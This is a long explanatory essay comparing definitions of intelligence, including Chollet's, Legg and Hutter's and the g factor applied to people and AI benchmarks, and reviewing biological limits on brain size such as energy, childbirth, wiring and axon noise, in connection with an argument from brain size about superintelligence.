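Chollet's 2019 definition, which Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues quote in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), equates intelligence with "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The measure takes account of a system's priors (the knowledge it starts with), its experience (such as practice or training data), and how far the new tasks differ from what it has already encountered.

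Suppose two players with the same starting knowledge reach the same standard in an unfamiliar card game, one after 100 games and the other after 10,000. The faster learner is more intelligent by Chollet's measure, although the two now play equally well. The gap in measured intelligence would be wider if the slower player had also started with a book of winning strategies. As Krakauer explains in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), Chollet worries that developers can give a system skill by using enough training data, so a high test score need not show any general ability to reason.

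Legg and Hutter's measure also gives higher scores to agents that learn fast, because a slow learner misses rewards while it is learning. But unlike Chollet's measure, it gives full credit to an agent whose designer has built in the answers.

Chollet's definition refers to knowledge and experience but not hardware. If two systems have the same knowledge and training data, and the one with more processors learns a new task from fewer examples, it is the more intelligent one. But developers who build a larger model usually also train it on more data. If the larger model does better only because it was trained on more data, it is no more intelligent on Chollet's measure. For the argument from brain size, we would need to know how much of a model's improvement comes from its size and how much from its training data.

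The definition also requires someone to choose the scope of tasks. Chollet is mainly interested in human-like intelligence, which he regards as general only in a limited sense.

### The no-free-lunch dispute

In an earlier essay, Chollet went further and wrote that there is "no such thing as 'general' intelligence". He relied on the no-free-lunch theorem, which he summarised as the claim that no problem-solving method can beat random chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky answered him in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

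A small example shows why the theorem is true. A machine prints three letters, each H or T, and all eight possible sequences are equally likely. After seeing two letters, you predict the third. If you always repeat the last letter, you are right for HHH, HTT, THH and TTT, which is four sequences out of eight. If you always choose the opposite letter, you are right for the other four. Any other rule also gets four right, because each opening pair is followed by H as often as by T.

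Yudkowsky accepts the mathematics but rejects the assumption that all sequences are equally likely. Anyone who believed it would still give tails an even chance after seeing a coin land heads a thousand times in a row. Our universe contains a lot of order, which a method can exploit. Suppose that, in the example, HHH and TTT each have a probability of 1/4 and the other six sequences 1/12 each. Repeating the last letter then works two-thirds of the time, and choosing the opposite works one-third of the time.

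He then describes a series of increasingly general ways to predict a coin. The narrowest always gives heads a 73% chance, which is ideal for a coin that lands heads 73% of the time but useless for one that lands heads 7% of the time.

Laplace's rule of succession learns from the tosses instead. After M heads and N tails, it gives the next toss this chance of landing heads:

(M + 1) ÷ (M + N + 2)

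Before any tosses, the rule gives heads a 50% chance. After four heads and no tails, it gives tails a one-in-six chance, and after 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives heads about a two-in-three chance. Within a couple of hundred tosses, it does nearly as well on the 73% coin as the method designed for that coin, and it can also adapt to the 7% coin.

A person can do better still on a sequence such as HTTHTTHTT. Laplace's rule ends up giving heads a one-in-three chance on each toss, while a person sees the pattern and predicts every toss. Yudkowsky ranks Solomonoff induction above people. This theoretical method considers every pattern a program could produce and favours the simple ones, much as Legg and Hutter's weights do. Nobody could run it, but it would learn any pattern that a short program can generate. On a fair coin, which has no pattern to learn, all the learning methods do nearly as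 well as always predicting a 50% chance of heads.

This answers the theorem, because it shows that some methods succeed in more of the environments we are likely to meet. But the methods in Yudkowsky's example are unusually easy to rank. Each can do nearly everything the previous one can, and more, so we don't have to decide which coins matter most. Bats and people are harder to rank because each can do things the other can't.

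Chollet also asks whether a human brain in an octopus's body would ever learn to use eight limbs. Yudkowsky replies that we can't yet tell whether the part of the brain that controls movement is rigid or merely has a head start. A rigid system would be like the rule that always estimates 73%. One with a head start would be like Laplace's rule after 72 heads and 26 tails, when its estimate is also 73%. After 1,000 tosses of the 7% coin, that estimate would typically fall to 13%, and it would keep falling with more tosses. He adds that people can learn to drive cars and fly aeroplanes, so they could probably learn to steer an octopus-like robot from a control panel even if the brain's movement system could not adapt by itself.

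### Is human intelligence specialised?

Chollet wrote that human intelligence specialises in "the problem of being human", just as an octopus's intelligence specialises in being an octopus. Yudkowsky replied that the human problem is far broader than the octopus's, which is why people have walked on the Moon. He added that people can cope there because the laws of physics are the same, so what they learnt on Earth still applies.

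Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI researcher Yann LeCun, agree with Chollet. They argue that people seem general to themselves because they can't see their own blind spots. Evolution made people good at what mattered for survival, such as walking and recognising objects, and these skills feel easy even though engineers find them very hard to reproduce. Chess feels difficult, but writing a program that beats every human is not especially hard. Goldfeder and colleagues say that Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best chess player in history, is good only by human standards, because humans in general are bad at chess.

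The chess example shows that people are far from the best possible performance, but not that they lack a general ability. Proponents of the argument from brain size could also use this example.

Goldfeder and colleagues report an objection from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk, who both say the brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people never have unlimited time or memory, and in practice can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. That is true of every physical machine as well. If being general requires handling most of the mathematically possible problems, nothing is general, and the word can't help us compare a person with a chess program.

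They also argue that a system with a fixed amount of energy has to divide it among its tasks, so a specialist that puts all its energy into a few tasks should beat a generalist at them. If the number of tasks is infinite, each gets almost nothing, so they reject Legg and Hutter's definition as impossible to achieve. But the definition doesn't require agents to divide their effort equally. The weights of all environments add up to no more than 1, so a finite number of simple environments carries nearly all the weight, and an agent could score well while failing in all the others.

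The energy argument is also weaker when tasks have something in common. Someone who learns algebra for physics doesn't have to learn it again for economics. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) shows that learning n tasks together from the same environment tightens the guaranteed limit on a model's error on new cases by a factor of about the square root of n. With 100 tasks, the limit would be about ten times tighter. This result concerns a guarantee rather than actual performance, and it wouldn't help with unrelated tasks, but it shows that a system doesn't always have to give something up to handle many tasks.

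Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing the idea of general intelligence with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", the ability to learn to outperform people at anything important that people do, and to do useful things that people can't. They would measure it by how fast a system adapts to new tasks. Systems can have more or less of this ability too, so Goldfeder and colleagues disagree with Yudkowsky mainly about whether "general" is the right word and whether specialised systems will outperform general ones.

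### The g factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. He proposed that a single general ability, g, was responsible. Researchers estimate g using the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much of the variation between people as possible.

This pattern is very reliable. According to Krakauer, the g factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in test scores. When researchers compared independently designed sets of tests, the resulting g scores had correlations above 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement. The g factor also predicts people's education, job performance and health.

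Correlations between test scores don't prove that the brain contains a single general ability. Krakauer separates g as a statistical summary of the scores, which few researchers dispute, from g as their cause, which many dispute. Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that tests could correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of smaller abilities. Suppose people have 100 independent skills of equal importance, and each test uses a random 50 of them. Two tests will share about 25 skills, and their scores will have a correlation of about 0.5. With ten such tests, a g factor would account for about 55% of the variation, which is well within the range found in human tests, even though these people have no general ability. Another theory is that skills start out separate and help each other to grow, as when better reading makes it easier to learn history.

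The g factor also doesn't measure how capable people are as a species. If everyone became twice as good at every test, the correlations between tests would stay the same. Legg and Hutter reject IQ as a measure for machines for a similar reason. An IQ score only places someone within a group, and machines differ too widely and change too quickly for that to be useful. So the g factor can't be used to measure how much more capable people are than chimpanzees, or how much more capable than people a machine could be.

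Also, a test that works for people may not work for machines. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, note that language models can already beat the average person on IQ tests. In people, a talent for such puzzles may go with many other abilities, but a machine may have the talent without them.

### A common factor in AI models

Krakauer applied the same statistics to AI models, treating each model as a person and each benchmark, or standard test, as part of an IQ test. He collected published scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to models from late 2025. Fewer than half of the possible scores were available.

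The scores were even more strongly correlated than human test scores are. Eight benchmarks had enough data to compare, and all 28 pairs were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.82. Nineteen models had scores on all five main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. For those models, a single factor, which Krakauer calls G, explained 90% of the variation in scores.

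This is partly because newer models are better at everything. When Krakauer removed the general improvement over time, G still explained 77% of the variation. He also cites Ilić and Gignac, who found a common factor that explained about 66% of the variation among 591 models. They preferred to call what it measured achievement rather than intelligence, because they found little sign that the models could solve unfamiliar problems.

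The "fall" in Krakauer's title is a decline over time in how much of the variation in benchmark scores G explains. Among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, G explained 92% of the variation on the five benchmarks. Among seven models from April to September 2024, it explained 77%. Among four later models, tested on a set of four benchmarks, it explained 64%. Krakauer believes that AI companies at first all relied on bigger models and more data, and then began to specialise, for example in step-by-step reasoning or tool use.

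There are other possible explanations. The average score rose from 59% to 80% between the first two periods, and Krakauer notes that a benchmark stops distinguishing between models as they approach full marks. The remaining differences are smaller and more affected by chance, which tends to weaken correlations. Seven models per period is also very few, and four is too few for a statistical test. In every group large enough to test, Krakauer found one significant factor and could not confirm a second.

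He also argues that G hides trade-offs, in which models gain ability in one area by losing it in another. When he removed G from the scores, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks became negative, with an average of −0.24. But the method would produce roughly this result even without trade-offs. The five benchmarks contribute almost equally to G, so after it is removed, each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero. A model that is above its own average on one benchmark must therefore be below it on another. With five benchmarks, this alone gives an average correlation of about −0.25.

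The more informative result is that scores on competition mathematics still correlated with scores on graduate-level science, and scores on school arithmetic with scores on programming. This suggests that systems have groups of related abilities beneath the common factor, as many psychologists believe people do.

Even if G did become weaker, the models did not become less able. Suppose one company's new model gains 30 points in mathematics and 10 in programming, while another's gains 10 in mathematics and 30 in programming. Both models are better in both domains, but scores in the two domains are now less closely correlated, so G explains less of the variation in scores.

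We also can't tell from the correlations why models improved. A single general ability would make scores rise together, but so would companies working on every benchmark at once or training their models on much the same internet data.

### Comparing minds without a single scale

Dhar and colleagues think that researchers should stop looking for a hidden quantity called intelligence. They point out that models that do well on puzzles designed to test it aren't always the ones users prefer, or the best at practical tasks. They define a model's generality as its average performance over a set of tasks, with each task weighted by how often it comes up. Because an average can hide important differences, they also suggest plotting success against difficulty. Two models can have the same average even if one fails only at very hard tasks and the other fails at trivial ones.

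This resembles Legg and Hutter's formula mathematically, but it weights tasks by practical importance instead of simplicity. It suits companies choosing a model for known work. It is less helpful for forecasts about superintelligence, because nobody knows which tasks will matter in a world that contains a superintelligence.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that any choice of weights is the right one. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in different environments. There are vast numbers of possible goals and environments, and no natural way to list or weigh them. If one formula gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another that is about equally plausible will always give a very different result.

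They also question whether people should be the standard example of general intelligence. People would fail at nearly all their goals in the deep sea, in interstellar space or inside the Earth's crust. They can't calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads or detect electric fields in water. On this view, judging a language model by tasks that suit people is a little like a dolphin judging people by how well they echolocate.

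The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence" that combines superhuman abilities with mistakes few people would make. An image-recognition program might reliably identify thousands of objects and then mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. Critics often say that such a mistake proves the system isn't intelligent. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that people fall for optical illusions, yet nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence.

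Their objection defeats the idea that every mind has a place on one line, such as Yudkowsky's line from the mouse to Einstein and beyond, but some comparisons are still possible. In the example with three environments, an agent that scored 0.7 in each would beat the generalist that scored 0.6 in each, whatever weights we used. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that chess machines are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure.

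This may be enough for the argument from brain size. Bostrom's superintelligence outperforms the best people in nearly every field, so almost any reasonable choice of weights would rank it above them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think such a system is much less likely than one with great strengths and odd weaknesses, because AI works so differently from a brain. But this prediction about what engineers will build doesn't follow from their view that intelligence has many dimensions, because that view allows a system to be better than people in all of them.

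### Which definitions let a larger system be more intelligent?

We need a test other than truth to choose between these definitions. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) borrows one from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who thought that a scientific definition should be close to ordinary usage, exact, simple and useful for discovering general laws. For example, biologists stopped counting whales as fish because the narrower category was more useful. By this standard, a good definition for the argument from brain size would let us find out whether size helps, rather than settling the question by definition.

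| Definition | When is the larger system more intelligent? |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's ratio of optimisation power to resources | Only if its optimisation power grows faster than the resources it uses |
| Optimisation power alone | If it steers outcomes further towards its goals |
| Legg and Hutter | If it earns more reward across all environments, with simple ones counting most |
| Chollet | If it learns new skills from less prior knowledge and experience |
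| Goldfeder and colleagues | If it adapts faster, or to more of the tasks that matter |
| Dhar and colleagues | They avoid the word, but it is more general if its average over the chosen tasks is higher |
| The g factor | Only relative to a group that takes the same tests |
| Chilson and Schwitzgebel | Only if it does better across nearly all goals and environments; otherwise it is just better at some things |

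## What keeps brains from growing larger?

The argument from brain size assumes that limits specific to biology keep brains from growing larger. Biologists have proposed several such limits: the food a brain needs, the width of the birth canal, the length of childhood, the wiring between neurons and the heat neurons give off.

Most of these limits make larger brains less advantageous, not impossible. As Yudkowsky explains in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), natural selection tends to shift energy between organs until a little more would add equally to the number of descendants whichever organ received it. If a little more energy would do more good in the immune system than in the brain, animals with slightly smaller brains and stronger immune systems will leave more offspring. Brains therefore stop growing when the drawbacks of more brain outweigh the benefits. Food that takes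 less effort to get lets brains grow larger, as does anything that makes them more useful.

### Energy

A neuron uses energy even when it isn't sending signals, because it must keep pumping ions (charged atoms) across its membrane to be ready to fire. It uses more when it sends signals. *From fossils to mind*, a 2023 review, attributes most of the brain's energy use to these two jobs. Some neurons use far more energy than others. The cerebellum, which coordinates movement, contains roughly 80% of the brain's neurons but uses only about 10% of its energy, while the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer, has about 20% of the neurons and uses nearly 60% of the energy.

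The human brain uses more than twice as large a share of the body's resting energy as the brains of other primates, which use about 9%, as Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel (2012) report in *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons*. The absolute amount is still small. At 20 watts, the brain uses about 413 kilocalories (kcal) a day, so a person with easy access to food could fuel a second one with about 100 grams of extra sugar a day.

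For a forager, the cost depends on how much food an hour's work brings in. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel estimated this for 11 species of primate, from marmosets to gorillas, by dividing each species' estimated daily energy needs by the hours it spends feeding. Their model has three parts, where M is body mass in kilograms:

- An hour of feeding brings in 25.4 × M^0.526 kcal.
- The body costs 70 × M^0.75 kcal a day.
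- The brain costs 6 kcal a day for every billion neurons.

A primate's energy needs rise faster with body mass than the energy it can take in per hour of feeding, so a large enough primate would not have time to eat all it needs. A 70-kilogram human with 86 billion neurons, living on an ape's raw diet, would need 2,210 kcal a day: 1,694 for the body and 516 for the brain. (The brain figure is based on a cross-species average per neuron, so it is somewhat higher than the 413 kcal a day that a 20-watt human brain uses.) An hour of feeding provides 237 kcal, so this person would have to eat for more than nine hours a day. A second 20-watt brain would add another hour and three-quarters.

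Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel take ten hours a day as the practical limit on feeding, since gorillas have never been known to feed for longer. With ten hours of feeding, their model allows at most 113 billion neurons, in a body of 64 kilograms. With eight hours, the limit falls to 53 billion neurons, in a body of only 24 kilograms. A gorilla whose brain made up 2% of its weight, as a human's does, would need 122 billion extra neurons and more than two extra hours of feeding a day, and gorillas already spend up to 80% of daylight hours eating. They conclude that great apes could sustain large bodies or large brains but not both, and that our ancestors overcame this limit by cooking, which gets more energy out of food.

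The model's accurate predictions of feeding times for baboons, chimpanzees and orangutans are weaker support than they seem, because its intake formula was derived from the feeding times of living primates. The formula also describes animals that live mostly on plants. In *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* (2016), Cornélio, de Bittencourt-Navarrete and colleagues replaced it with a foraging rate that doesn't depend on body size. At 500 kcal an hour, which they think meat and better foraging could provide, their formula implies that a moderately active 70-kilogram human could support 100 billion neurons by foraging for about six hours a day, though they report five.

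Cornélio and colleagues also doubt that cooking came early enough. *Homo erectus*, which had an estimated 62 billion neurons, appeared about 1.8 million years ago, but the oldest strong evidence of controlled fire in their review comes from hearths in Israel about 790,000 years old. Ancient campfires leave few traces, so earlier cooking remains possible. They also fed mice either raw or roasted beef for four days and found that roasting did not increase the energy the mice got from it. The experiment did not test plant foods, which Herculano-Houzel thinks cooking also makes easier to digest.

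Whether fire or meat was responsible makes little difference to the argument from brain size, because on both accounts a better food supply could support more neurons. *Counter-gradient variation and the expensive tissue hypothesis explain parallel brain size reductions* reports smaller brains in high-altitude rodent populations than in lowland ones, as we would expect if a shortage of energy or oxygen keeps brains small.

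An animal could also support a larger brain by saving energy elsewhere. In 1995 Aiello and Wheeler proposed the expensive-tissue hypothesis, which holds that as our ancestors' diet improved they could manage with a smaller gut, and the energy this saved went to the brain. Later tests have had mixed results. Navarrete and colleagues compared 100 species of mammal in 2011 and found that the gut and other energy-intensive organs did not tend to be smaller in species with larger brains, though these species did tend to have less fat. Studies of fish support the hypothesis better. *Comparative support for the expensive tissue hypothesis* found that cichlids with larger brains have shorter guts, and Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2015), in *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity*, describe the same trade-off in guppies bred for brain size. The guppies are the better evidence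 because the breeders changed the brain and the gut changed with it.

In *Testing the expensive-tissue hypothesis' prediction of inter-tissue competition using causal modelling*, Bezerra, Helle and colleagues (2024) report what they call the first such test in humans. They scanned 70 young women of South Asian ancestry and estimated how investment in the brain affects other organs and muscle. The estimated effect was negative, as the hypothesis predicts, but the margin of error ran from a strong negative effect to a weak positive one. They did not measure the gut because it moves too much to scan easily.

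Humans seem to have met the energy needs of a larger brain mainly by using more energy in total. *Metabolic acceleration and the evolution of human brain size and life history* (Pontzer, Brown and colleagues, 2016) measured the energy use of humans and great apes by tracking how labelled water leaves the body. After adjusting for body size and activity, it found that humans use about 400 kcal a day more than chimpanzees and bonobos, 635 more than gorillas and 820 more than orangutans. The smallest of these differences is roughly the energy a human brain uses in a day. Humans also had the most body fat, so they can't have freed up energy for their brains by going without fat. *Metabolic scaling, energy allocation tradeoffs, and the evolution of humans' unique metabolism* (Yegian, Heymsfield and colleagues, 2024) likewise finds that humans use exceptionally large amounts of energy both at rest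 and in activity, whereas other primates have to trade one against the other.

Energy does limit brain size, but that limit has already risen a lot in our own lineage. The limit is a better explanation for why gorillas don't have human-sized brains than for why human brains didn't grow even larger.

### Childbirth and childhood

According to *Take it to the limit* (2023), human newborns weigh about twice as much as newborn great apes, but their brains are only 28% of the size of their mothers', compared with an average of 43% in other primates. The traditional explanation, known as the obstetrical dilemma, is that babies have to be born before their heads grow too big for a pelvis that is a compromise between walking and childbirth. Upright walking favours a compact pelvis, with the hips close to the base of the spine, while childbirth favours a wide birth canal.

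In 2012 Dunsworth and colleagues proposed that the mother's metabolism ends pregnancy. According to *Genetic studies of gestational duration and preterm birth*, their hypothesis is that the fetus needs more and more energy until the mother can hardly supply it, and the metabolic stress triggers labour through her hormones. If this is right, a wider pelvis would not by itself lead to a longer pregnancy or a larger newborn brain.

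*Take it to the limit* criticises the metabolic explanation, while *There is an obstetrical dilemma* (Grunstra, Betti and colleagues, 2023) defends the pelvic one. *Obstetrical Constraints and the Origin of Extended Postnatal Brain Maturation* (2024) still treats when and how these pressures shaped human birth as an open question. The two explanations may be compatible. *Humans as inverted bats* (2019) points out that some hypotheses are about the mechanism that limits a pregnancy, while others are about why that mechanism evolved. The mother's metabolism could start labour at nine months because, over many generations, women whose labour started later were more likely to die in childbirth.

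The birth canal limits the size of the newborn's head, not the adult's. Humans are born with 28% of their adult brain size, so an adult brain of 1,350 cubic centimetres implies a newborn brain of about 380. If they were born with 43%, the average for other primates, the same newborn brain would grow to only about 880 cubic centimetres, and if they were born with 14%, it would grow to 2,700. A species can therefore double its adult brain without widening the birth canal, provided that its young can do the extra growing after birth.

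Our ancestors may have done something like this. *Dynamic finite-element simulations reveal early origin of complex human birth pattern* (2022) used computer models to pass fetal heads of different sizes through reconstructed pelvises of australopithecines, early upright walkers with brains about a third as large as ours. The heads generally didn't fit if the newborn's brain was as large relative to an adult's as it is in apes. This suggests that babies already had small brains for their species before adult brains tripled in size, and that a tight birth canal did not prevent that growth.

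A larger brain required more growth during childhood, which takes a lot of energy. Kuzawa, Chugani and colleagues (2014), in *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development*, used brain scans to estimate how much glucose the brain uses from birth to adulthood. At its peak in childhood, the brain uses the equivalent of 66% of the body's resting energy use and 43% of the child's total daily energy needs. Children's bodies grow slowest when their brains use the most glucose, which suggests that human childhood is so long partly because the brain's energy use slows the body's growth.

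On these figures, doubling the size of a child's brain would raise the child's daily food needs by 43% or slow its growth still further. Parents would have to find the extra food for years before the larger brain brought any benefit. The related maternal energy hypothesis holds that brain size depends on how much energy a mother can provide early in her offspring's life. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* describes it as well supported in humans and large-brained apes, although neither it nor competing hypotheses explain brain size in all mammals. The energy demands of childhood may therefore limit brain size more than the adult's food supply or the birth canal does.

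### Wiring, noise and heat

A larger brain needs longer connections, and each neuron needs more of them to stay equally well connected. In a fully connected network of 10 neurons, each neuron has 9 connections, while in one of 1,000 each has 999. Real brains are nowhere near fully connected, but if the number of neurons doubles, each still needs twice as many connections to reach the same share of the others.

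Signals also take longer to cross a larger brain unless its axons are faster, and faster axons have to be thicker. Scientific American reports that doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use but makes its pulses only about 40% faster. If a brain becomes twice as wide, its volume grows eightfold and its signals have twice as far to go, so they must travel twice as fast to arrive in the same time. That requires doubling the axon's width twice, since 1.4 × 1.4 is about 2. An axon four times as wide and twice as long fills 32 times the space, but the brain has only eight times the room. Bostrom's 60-centimetre biological brain relies on signals travelling at top speed, and a brain that sent all its signals that fast would have little space for anything but wiring.

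In larger brains, axons are thicker and neurons make more connections, but not enough to prevent longer delays or keep the neurons equally well connected. Neurons with similar jobs cluster in modules, with fewer direct links between modules. The neurobiologist Mark Changizi argues that the many specialised areas of a large brain are mostly a way of coping with this problem, rather than a sign of greater intelligence. Even with these compromises, wiring takes up a growing share of the volume as brains get bigger.

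How badly this affects a brain depends on its design. In most mammals, larger brains have larger neurons, which are spread further apart. In primates, only a few of the neurons are larger. An owl monkey has about twice the brain mass of a marmoset and about twice as many neurons, while a rodent with twice the brain mass of another has only 60% more. At that rate, a rodent with 86 billion neurons, the number in a 1.4-kilogram human brain, would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms.

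Neurons can't keep shrinking to make room, because thin axons are noisy. An axon fires when ion channels, tiny gates made of protein, open and let charged atoms through its membrane. The random jostling of molecules at body temperature sometimes opens a gate by accident. One accidental opening makes no difference in a thick axon with many gates, but it can set off a false signal in a thin axon, which has few. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his collaborators calculated that axons become unusable at a width of about 150 to 200 nanometres. The thinnest axons in the brain probably already produce about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than a hundred. Stiffer gates would open by accident less often, but they would take more energy to open.

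There is much less evidence that heat limits brain size. Nearly all the energy a brain uses ends up as heat, and a brain twice as wide, built of the same tissue, would produce eight times as much heat with only four times the surface. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* lists heat among the drawbacks of a larger brain but doesn't estimate how large the effect is. *The Possible Role of Body Temperature in Modulating Brain and Body Sizes* (2022) explores whether temperature influenced our ancestors' brains. A second 20-watt brain would add about a fifth to the heat a resting human body produces, and people produce far more than that when they run. The harder problem would be getting the heat out of the skull, which depends on blood flow.

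Laughlin doubts that any of this amounts to a hard limit. He expects "a law of diminishing returns" as brains get larger. Elephants already have brains of roughly five kilograms, so an animal can grow and run a brain more than three times as heavy as ours. But 97% of an elephant's neurons are in its cerebellum. According to *Evolutionary neuroeconomic adaptations of fast-spiking neurons in the human neocortex* (2026), humans have about 16 billion neurons in the cortex, more than elephants or whales and the most anyone has recorded in a mammal. So the elephant doesn't show that a brain could have more cortical neurons than ours.

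### Are human brains at their limit?

If some limit held human brains at exactly their present size, we wouldn't expect to find healthy people with much larger ones. Yudkowsky conceded in 2013 that head size may not be at a hard limit. He accepted that difficult childbirth could explain why nobody is born with a head three times the usual size, but some people have larger heads than average and their mothers survived. He puts a brain 25% larger than average within the normal human range. Such a brain would use about five extra watts, or roughly 100 kcal a day.

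These people show that the average brain size is not a hard limit, but they don't show that a higher average would do little harm. Suppose that one baby in a hundred has a head too large to be born safely, and that a small increase in average brain size would make it two in a hundred. Natural selection would then work against the increase, even though 98 births in a hundred would still go well.

Neanderthals are Yudkowsky's other example. In the figures that Cornélio and colleagues collected, Neanderthal brains range from 1,200 to 1,500 cubic centimetres and those of *Homo sapiens* from 1,250 to 1,400, so the largest Neanderthal brains were about 7% larger than the largest of ours. Neanderthals also weighed 70 to 90 kilograms, compared with about 70 for *Homo sapiens* in the same figures, and some of the extra brain tissue may have been needed to control a heavier body. Neanderthals are good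 evidence that a close relative could give birth to children with somewhat larger brains than ours and get enough food to support those brains, but they provide little evidence about whether it could have managed brains twice the size.

Some researchers believe that human brains have shrunk in recent millennia. DeSilva and colleagues argued in 2021 that skulls show a decline beginning about 3,000 years ago. Villmoare and Grabowski reanalysed the data the following year and found no such decline. If brains did shrink, the birth canal is unlikely to be the reason unless it had narrowed. A poorer diet, smaller bodies, or brains that did the same work with fewer neurons could explain the change. The evidence is too disputed to support either side of the argument from brain size.

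Yudkowsky concludes that there has been no strong selection for larger brains as such in very recent evolution. He suggests two possible reasons. Extra intelligence may no longer have led to enough extra descendants. The mathematician John von Neumann, his usual example of extreme intelligence, had only one child. Alternatively, extra neurons may no longer have added enough intelligence. Only the second reason would weaken the argument from brain size, because reproductive success is irrelevant to machine intelligence. We can't determine which reason is right from skulls, because they show the size at which brains stopped growing, not what larger brains could have done.

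### Limits of primates and limits of networks

The birth canal and the hours available for feeding limit brain size because of how primates live, not because of anything inherent to neurons. Caesareans bypass the birth canal, and supermarkets remove the need to spend the day finding and eating food. The limit set by a long childhood is largely of the same kind, because it depends on how much food parents can provide while a child's brain grows.

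The energy a neuron uses and the noise in thin axons are more fundamental limits, because they come from the materials of living cells. Better food can supply the energy but doesn't reduce the amount needed, and it has no effect on the noise. A network made of something other than cells would have different levels of energy use and noise, though not necessarily zero.

As a physical network grows, its signals have further to travel, and each part must either make more connections or connect to a smaller share of the whole. A better design can reduce these problems, as the small neurons of primates do, but it can't remove them. Muehlhauser and AISafety.info explain the size of the human brain by the birth canal, which is the easiest limit to escape. Without that limit, and with unlimited food, human brains could probably have grown larger, but each further increase would have added more wiring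 and delay. Nobody has worked out at what size these drawbacks would have outweighed the benefit.

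## Do larger brains make animals and people more intelligent?

Biological limits on brain size matter to the argument from brain size only if larger brains would have been better. Biologists have studied this by giving the same puzzles to many species, and psychologists by comparing people's test scores with their brain size. In both cases, larger brains tend to go with better performance. But the link is loose, and the measure of brain size that best predicts performance depends on which animals researchers compare.

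### How to measure a brain

The simplest measure is the weight of the whole brain, but elephants have heavier brains than ours and a sperm whale's can weigh 9 kilograms. A common explanation is that a larger body needs more brain to run it. But dividing brain weight by body weight overrates small animals. BuzzFeed News' *Does (Brain) Size Matter?* (2015) gives the example of marmosets, monkeys not known for their intelligence, whose brains make up 2.7% of their body weight, compared with 2% for humans.

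In the 1970s many researchers settled on the encephalisation quotient (EQ), invented by Harry Jerison of the University of California, Los Angeles. It divides an animal's brain mass by the brain mass expected for a mammal of its body mass. According to *The elephant brain in numbers*, people have an EQ of 7 to 8, whales and dolphins about 3 and African elephants 1.3. An EQ of 1.3 means that an elephant's brain is about 30% heavier than the nearly 4 kilograms expected for a typical mammal of its size.

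The encephalisation quotient (EQ) ranks humans highest, but it also ranks elephants alongside walruses, camels and squirrels. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* points out that capuchin monkeys have a higher EQ than gorillas, even though gorillas have greater cognitive ability.

Another approach is to count neurons, especially those in the cerebral cortex. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* proposes that the number of cortical neurons largely determines what a species can do. This would explain why elephants, which have fewer cortical neurons than we do, aren't more intelligent than us. But researchers gave up on earlier measures partly because people didn't rank first, so the fact that people rank first on this one is only weak evidence for it. A better test is whether cortical neuron counts predict how other species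 rank against each other in intelligence.

### Testing many species

In *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others?*, Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson (2006) gathered 30 usable procedures of nine kinds from published laboratory experiments on primates, covering 24 genera (groups of closely related species, such as the macaques). In one kind, the animal had to work food off a bent wire, which sometimes meant pushing the food away first. In another, it saw several crossing strings and could pull only one, so it had to work out beforehand which string led to the food.

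Deaner and his co-authors ranked the genera within each procedure and then used a statistical model to test whether the same genera kept doing well. No genus was especially good at one kind of problem, but some did better than others overall, and great apes outperformed the other groups. However, the analysis included only kinds of problem on which earlier researchers had found differences between species, so it shows that such differences tend to favour the same animals, but not how often species perform alike. Some samples were also tiny, and one of the rankings that put chimpanzees above macaques relied on five chimpanzees.

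In 2007 Deaner and colleagues compared the overall results with eight measures of brain size. Grand Valley State University's *Bigger Is Smarter!* reports that performance was predicted well by the size of the whole brain and of the neocortex, which makes up most of the cerebral cortex, but not by the measures that corrected for body size. Deaner still thought that some correction was probably necessary. Men generally have larger brains than women, but there is no consistent difference in their IQs, and he found it hard to imagine that elephants and whales are smarter than people. But he argued that a full correction is a mistake, because larger species may really be more intelligent. They tend to live longer, for example, so they have longer to benefit from being adaptable.

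*A farewell to EQ* estimates the correction for body size from primate species in which males are much heavier than females. If the two sexes are equally intelligent, males must need their extra brain mass because their bodies are larger. The brain then has to grow in proportion to body mass to the power of 0.27, so an animal with twice the body mass needs about 21% more brain to be equally intelligent. This correction is much smaller than the usual ones for mammals, and it fits the results of primate experiments better than EQ does. But it gives an odd result for elephants. A five-tonne elephant weighs about 70 times as much as a person, so it would need a brain just over three times the size of ours to be as intelligent as we are. Elephants do have brains that large, so either they are as intelligent as people or a gram of elephant brain contributes less to intelligence than a gram of human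 brain.

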